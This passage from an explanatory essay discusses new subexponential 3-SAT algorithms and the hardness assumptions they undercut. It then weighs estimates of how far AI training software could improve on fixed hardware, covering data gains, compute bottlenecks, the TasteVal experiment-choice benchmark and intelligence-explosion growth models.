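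Better constants would not make the method practical. Majdoddin defined a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and estimated that none of them can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The estimate comes from a proved bound but leaves out lower-order terms. Dias and Lima proved that, under their model of its running time, one version of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps on typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. A practical subexponential algorithm would probably need a new idea, but neither result rules out such an algorithm.

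### Which hardness results lost their support

If an assumption is false, the results derived from it may still be true, but they need another argument. Refuting ETH would also refute SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

Some of the derived results turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the new algorithms also give subexponential methods for Independent Set, the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. Finding a clique, a set in which every two points are linked, is the same problem with linked and unlinked pairs swapped. Other results, including two on Fortnow's list, have lost their support but have not been shown false. One, from ETH, is that finding a clique of k points among n takes about n^(ck) steps for some constant c. The other, from SETH, is that no algorithm for finding two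 perpendicular vectors in a list of n is substantially faster than checking all n^2 pairs.

Most of the exponential lower bounds need only a small change. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For tours on a flat map of N points, ETH ruled out algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √N, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of N^0.49. At N = one million, √N is 1,000 and N^0.49 is 871. But some sharper results are lost, because the older hypothesis can't distinguish exponents that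 differ only by logarithmic factors.

Two assumptions about polynomial-time problems failed in the same month. Theorists had assumed that the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, takes essentially n^2 steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes essentially n^3. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Anthropic obtained algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for the first problem and, when distances are whole numbers, n^2.9995 for the second. Ignoring constants, the new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a billion numbers, and only 14 per cent for 10^80 numbers.

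### Why P versus NP stays open

ETH implied that P differs from NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be faster than 2^(cn). Refuting ETH removes that argument but doesn't show that P equals NP. That would take an algorithm far faster than the new ones. At n = one million, n^3 is about 2^60, whereas the new bound is about 2^706,000 even with a hidden constant of 1. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP either, which would require showing that no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT exists.

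The new algorithms don't even give subexponential methods for all NP problems. A reduction can translate any of them into 3-SAT, but it often produces many more variables. For example, the problem might be to find a set of points that forms a single connected piece in a network of n points. A natural formula records for each point which neighbour leads towards a chosen centre, which takes about log₂ n yes-or-no variables per point. With n log n variables, the new exponent is larger than n, so the method is worse than trying every set of points. Fortnow explains that, for similar reasons, the refutation gives nothing new for Subset Sum or for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT with an exponent that grows more slowly than every fixed power of the number of variables, even the power 0.01.

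### How much weight an unproved limit can bear

Two years before these refutations, Gasarch listed the reasons for believing each assumption. The first was always that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. P ≠ NP had a second reason: a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, so failures on many different problems all count as evidence for P ≠ NP. The case for the 3SUM assumption was weaker, since only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to it.

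The failed searches were good evidence about present practice, because people were looking for algorithms they could use, and there is still no usable subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. They were weaker evidence for the assumptions, which covered all possible algorithms, because researchers had examined only the kinds they knew how to invent. A failed search is stronger evidence the more thorough it is, and AI systems can now search much more widely. Assumptions can also turn out to be true. Gasarch notes that a fourth favourite assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, has now been proved.

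A proven limit is much firmer than one based on failed searches, which can disappear as soon as someone finds a better method. No AI system will sort every list of a billion numbers with 20 billion comparisons, and no chip will erase random bits at room temperature using less energy than the Landauer bound on average. Getting around such a limit requires changing the task or the kind of operation. Proven limits can still be misapplied, as when Jordan found a quantum computer that did not satisfy an assumption behind Lloyd's speed limit.

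For 3-SAT with 1,000 variables and 4,260 clauses, the 1.307^n method takes at most about 10^116 steps. The proved minimum is not much more than the time needed to read the formula's 12,780 entries. These bounds leave room for a worst-case speedup of up to about 10^112 times, but nobody knows how much of it any algorithm can achieve.

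## How far could AI software improve on fixed hardware?

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to train a capable AI model, so estimates of how much the software could improve rely on past trends and comparisons with the human brain. One detailed estimate is that it could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. That range is based on guesses about learning, not physical law, and some of the past progress that makes it seem plausible depended on increasingly large training runs.

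### Measuring progress in software

Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If new methods reach last year's level with a tenth of the computation, training efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is the actual training computation multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new methods is equivalent to one of 10^26 FLOP with the old ones. "Software" here includes the training data as well as the algorithms.

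Most estimates of software progress come from lists of published models. The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and track how the computation needed to reach it falls over time. With few models to compare, this can give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical formula to all the models, but the result then depends on the formula. One such study assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, and a critic calculated that this could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

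In a 2026 review, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the available studies of the rate of improvement. The studies' central estimates run from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year, with error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's own best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Compounded over three years, that range becomes 8-fold to 125,000-fold. The guess includes post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, for which there is very little public data. It also depends on test scores, which can rise faster than real ability if developers train their models for the tests.

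### Better data and bigger budgets

A tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency would amount to a nearly million-fold gain over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The review finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models have broadly similar designs. It suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that a few design changes saved more computation as training runs grew.

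Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that gains credited to algorithms come mostly from better data, and Patel and Han (2026) tested this claim in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

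Data quality may matter less for large models. Patel and Han point out that a large model has more spare capacity than a small one to absorb poor text. Many design changes also made very large runs stable enough to finish, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Most of the data collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from better filtering must eventually run out.

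Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing modern transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that developers used for language before transformers. Epoch AI's review gives the transformer's advantage as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The current version of the paper gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold, measured at two fixed levels of loss.

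Extrapolating to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold. The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352-fold, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. The benefits of the first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

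This matters for fixed hardware because training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, and each larger run gained more from a change that researchers had made only once. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63 per cent a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays constant at a factor of two. If budgets stopped growing, the 63 per cent annual rise would stop.

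Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 76-fold from 2012 to 2023 at a constant budget of around 10^15 FLOP, including rough figures for better data. That is about 1.5-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's result and far below tenfold. This rate is probably too low for today's largest runs, because the transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters and neither study included post-training. Epoch AI also notes in its review that models improved a good deal over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and attributes this mainly to better data.

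Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also make software progress look faster than it would be on fixed hardware. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent of the computation to train, but someone had to train BERT first. A developer who has to train both models on the same chips saves no training computation on the first pair, although the small model needs less computation to run afterwards.

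A developer with fixed hardware could still benefit from a new design as important as the transformer. If the design's advantage grows with scale, a developer with large computers would get most of that advantage immediately. Such a design may be hard to find, because it may look mediocre, or even worse than existing designs, in small tests.

### From a human lifetime to 16 orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the remaining room for software improvement in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on the same chips. Their estimate starts when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers.

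Davidson and Houlden compare AI with a person, who uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn everything an adult expert knows. Spread over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, that is 10^15 operations a second. Counting each of the brain's 700 trillion synaptic firings a second as one operation gives nearly the same total. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP, and that once trained it does as much per operation as a human expert. Such an AI would be four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

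They then list ways in which a learner could be more efficient than a person:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 | 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 | 10 |
| Data of higher quality | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
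| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 | 10 |

The first row has the widest range. The brain has around 10^14 synapses but, at one observation a second, takes in only about 10^9 observations in 30 years. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for language models, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need two million times as many observations. The other guesses have less support. The third row, for example, is based on how much faster people learn from an outstanding teacher, and the fourth on the fact that a synapse can respond only to its neighbours, while a training program can adjust every weight in a network at once.

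Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, or about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

The companion essay by Davidson and colleagues assumes a starting model that uses 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than the brain, and estimates that software could improve by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, or about 12. Another version of the essay gives about 13. The total depends on the starting model because it measures the distance from a future AI to the limit, and a less efficient AI starts further from that limit.

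### How much of the estimate is a limit?

Measured gains overlap about as much as Davidson and Houlden allow for in their high estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 gave only a 7.9-fold gain together, and Patel and Han got 15-fold instead of 44-fold. On a logarithmic scale, both results are about 70 per cent of the full product. The same discount would reduce the table's high figure from 14 orders of magnitude to 10, and its low figure, which Davidson and Houlden did not adjust, from 4 to a little under 3.

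The list also has an overlap that this discount doesn't cover. Language models already adjust all their weights at once, share weights across a text and train on far more data than any person sees. If an AI with these advantages still needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person, it must be much worse than the brain in other ways. Counting the advantages again as room for improvement assumes that researchers can remove those weaknesses without losing any of the advantages.

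A gain in efficiency can also mean two things. A gain of eleven orders of magnitude, the middle of the range, could mean training an AI of the same ability with 10^17 FLOP instead of 10^28. A single Rubin chip could do that training in about six seconds. Or it could mean using the same 10^28 FLOP to reach an ability that would take 10^39 FLOP with the old methods. Davidson and Houlden intend only the second meaning, and agree that no software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top expert. But nobody can check a claim about what a 10^39-FLOP run would achieve, because the run is far larger than communication delays would allow in three months. Its results can only be extrapolated.

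The first row of the table mixes the two meanings. In a calculation based on scaling laws for language models, a well-proportioned model could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation, which is a saving at equal ability. Taken literally, that means about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train a network of 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 learned from a similar amount of text in 2019 and was far below human ability. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best proportions for a brain may be completely different. This doubt matters because the factor supplies up to 5 of the 14 orders at the high end.

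The estimate doesn't rely on any physical law. The brain is good evidence that some learner can reach human ability with roughly 10^24 operations, provided that one synaptic firing is worth about one FLOP. But this comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, and a chip may not be able to run the brain's methods as efficiently as the brain does. No working example exists for the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden themselves note, as a further reason for doubt, that the largest gain they know of at a fixed level of ability is two orders of magnitude in three years, for models as good as GPT-2.

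### Two ceilings that are certain

A machine with M bits of memory can hold at most 2^M combinations of program and data. For any task with a numerical score and a time limit, one of these combinations must therefore achieve the highest score possible on that machine. A terabyte allows about 10^(2.4 × 10^12) combinations, so nobody can find the best one by trying them all, or tell from this argument how well it performs. A program with M bits of memory also cannot reliably store the answers to more than M unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of a series of coin tosses came up heads.

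The other ceiling concerns data. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^20 possibilities, about a million. If a learner has to identify one of a billion equally likely passwords from 20 such answers, it will succeed at most about once in a thousand times, whatever its algorithm. In general,

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

where W is some fact about the world, D is all the data the learner has received, M is now the trained model, and I is the number of bits of information that two things share. Generating synthetic data from D can't raise the limit, because that is only another way of processing D.

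This ceiling is low for some subjects and very high for others. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a program that plays imperfectly lacks computation rather than data. The same is true of much of mathematics. But a program can't work out the boiling point of a new compound from data that don't determine it, however much it computes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow rapid AI progress without stopping it. AI researchers often lack data on how a new training method will perform, and getting those data takes computing power.

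### Experiments need hardware

Research takes both thought and experiments. If neither can fully replace the other, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips will soon be waiting for results. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) make this bottleneck central to their objection to a software explosion.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, the pace of research is

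R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L is the amount of thinking and K the computing power for experiments, both relative to their starting levels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(L × K), so 900 times as much thinking makes research 30 times as fast. When σ is 0.7, the same increase makes it only 4.5 times as fast, and even unlimited thinking can't raise it beyond about 5 times. Erdil and Barnett take the figure of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They conclude that with such an elasticity a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

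They concede that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Their other evidence is that AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments of any field of software, and also the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. That fits their view but doesn't show how far thought could replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ with two models and got opposite answers. In their basic model, thinking and computing power easily substitute for each other. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ came out near zero, which would mean that extra thinking is almost useless without extra chips.

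In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson and Houlden call such bottlenecks the best objection to an explosion, then argue against it. They say that the experiments that matter most are about as large as the biggest training runs. Developers could never run many of these, because the biggest runs grew along with the supply of chips, yet software still progressed. They add that better researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. In one survey, AI researchers expected to progress only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power.

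The survey is weak evidence about σ. With suitable weights, the formula can produce a 40 per cent slowdown whether σ is 1 or 0.7, and the two values give very different results only when thinking has grown far more than computing power. The reply about experiments the size of the biggest runs is better, but those runs kept getting larger, and researchers could look for methods that only worked at each new size. Davidson and Houlden lower their own estimate of future progress for this reason. Some work needs little hardware, though. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could test many ways of filtering data by trial and error.

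Besides chips, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, the computing power to run AI researchers, and the computing power to train their successors as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI that does the same work with less computation from AI that can do new kinds of work. In its model, if some research tasks still need a human, reducing the computation AI needs for the other tasks helps less and less. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments.

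### How well do models choose experiments?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, so this skill can substitute for more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it in 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A typical problem, though not one used in the test, is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments on a single H100, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

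If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so their ability to surpass the experts is improving much more slowly than their speed at matching them.

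A rising multiplier weakens Erdil and Barnett's objection without refuting it. In the formula above, the maximum speed of research is proportional to K, so making each experiment count twice as much doubles that maximum, even when σ is 0.7. But the test kept the hardware constant, so it doesn't measure σ. Its experiments were also small. An H100 performs at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in 40 hours, and training one of the largest language models takes millions of times as much.

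The problems also gave quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the 540 sampled model solutions contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so this doesn't show that the models were less original.

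Predicting results could save more experiments, because researchers can skip any whose outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of it by late 2030.

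Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into existing forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better choice of experiments is enough to make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these extrapolations naive because the forecasts assume that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in frontier research as it did on a single chip. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whether progress can sustain itself depends on how much work people still do. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

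### What a ceiling does to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden's own growth model keeps hardware constant and follows software from one doubling to the next:

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p, about 0.3, reflects how little is gained by having more researchers work in parallel. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and progress slows if r is less than 1.

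Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates are that r is 1.2 and that automating research speeds up software progress eightfold, from one doubling every three months to one every 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take about 3 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 11 months. To avoid this, they set a ceiling on software and lower r by the same amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. Counted in doublings, this happens only a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and 58 per cent of the way if it starts at 2.4.

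How much the ceiling's position matters therefore depends on r. If the ceiling is N doublings away, the highest speed, as a multiple of the speed just after automation, is approximately

2^(pN(1 − (1 + ln r)/r))

for a starting r above 1. Davidson and Houlden measure the distance to the ceiling in years of AI progress at the recent pace. On their assumptions, a year of progress equals eight doublings of software. The table gives the highest speed for two positions of the ceiling.

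| Starting r | Ceiling 7 years away | Ceiling 14 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.4 | 13 | 160 |

At the middle estimate of r, doubling the distance to the ceiling hardly changes the highest speed, although software ends up far better. If r is 2.4, which is within the estimated range, the same change makes the highest speed about 13 times greater.

The ceiling also limits the most dramatic forecasts. Davidson and Houlden find an 18 per cent chance that software alone will deliver at least ten years of AI progress within one year. Their simulations draw the distance to the ceiling uniformly from 6 to 16 years of progress. In 40 per cent of them, fewer than ten years of progress remain, so the chance is zero. In the other 60 per cent, the chance must average 30 per cent to give 18 per cent overall. They put the chance of at least three years of progress in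 one year at 57 per cent, and this depends less on the ceiling because every ceiling they consider leaves room for it.

The evidence for r is no better than the evidence for the ceiling. Epoch AI's review says that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Faster software progress than those estimates assumed would raise r. But the estimates also count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, and correcting this would lower it. The review concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible. How r falls is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say it could stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or drop much earlier if many of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments.
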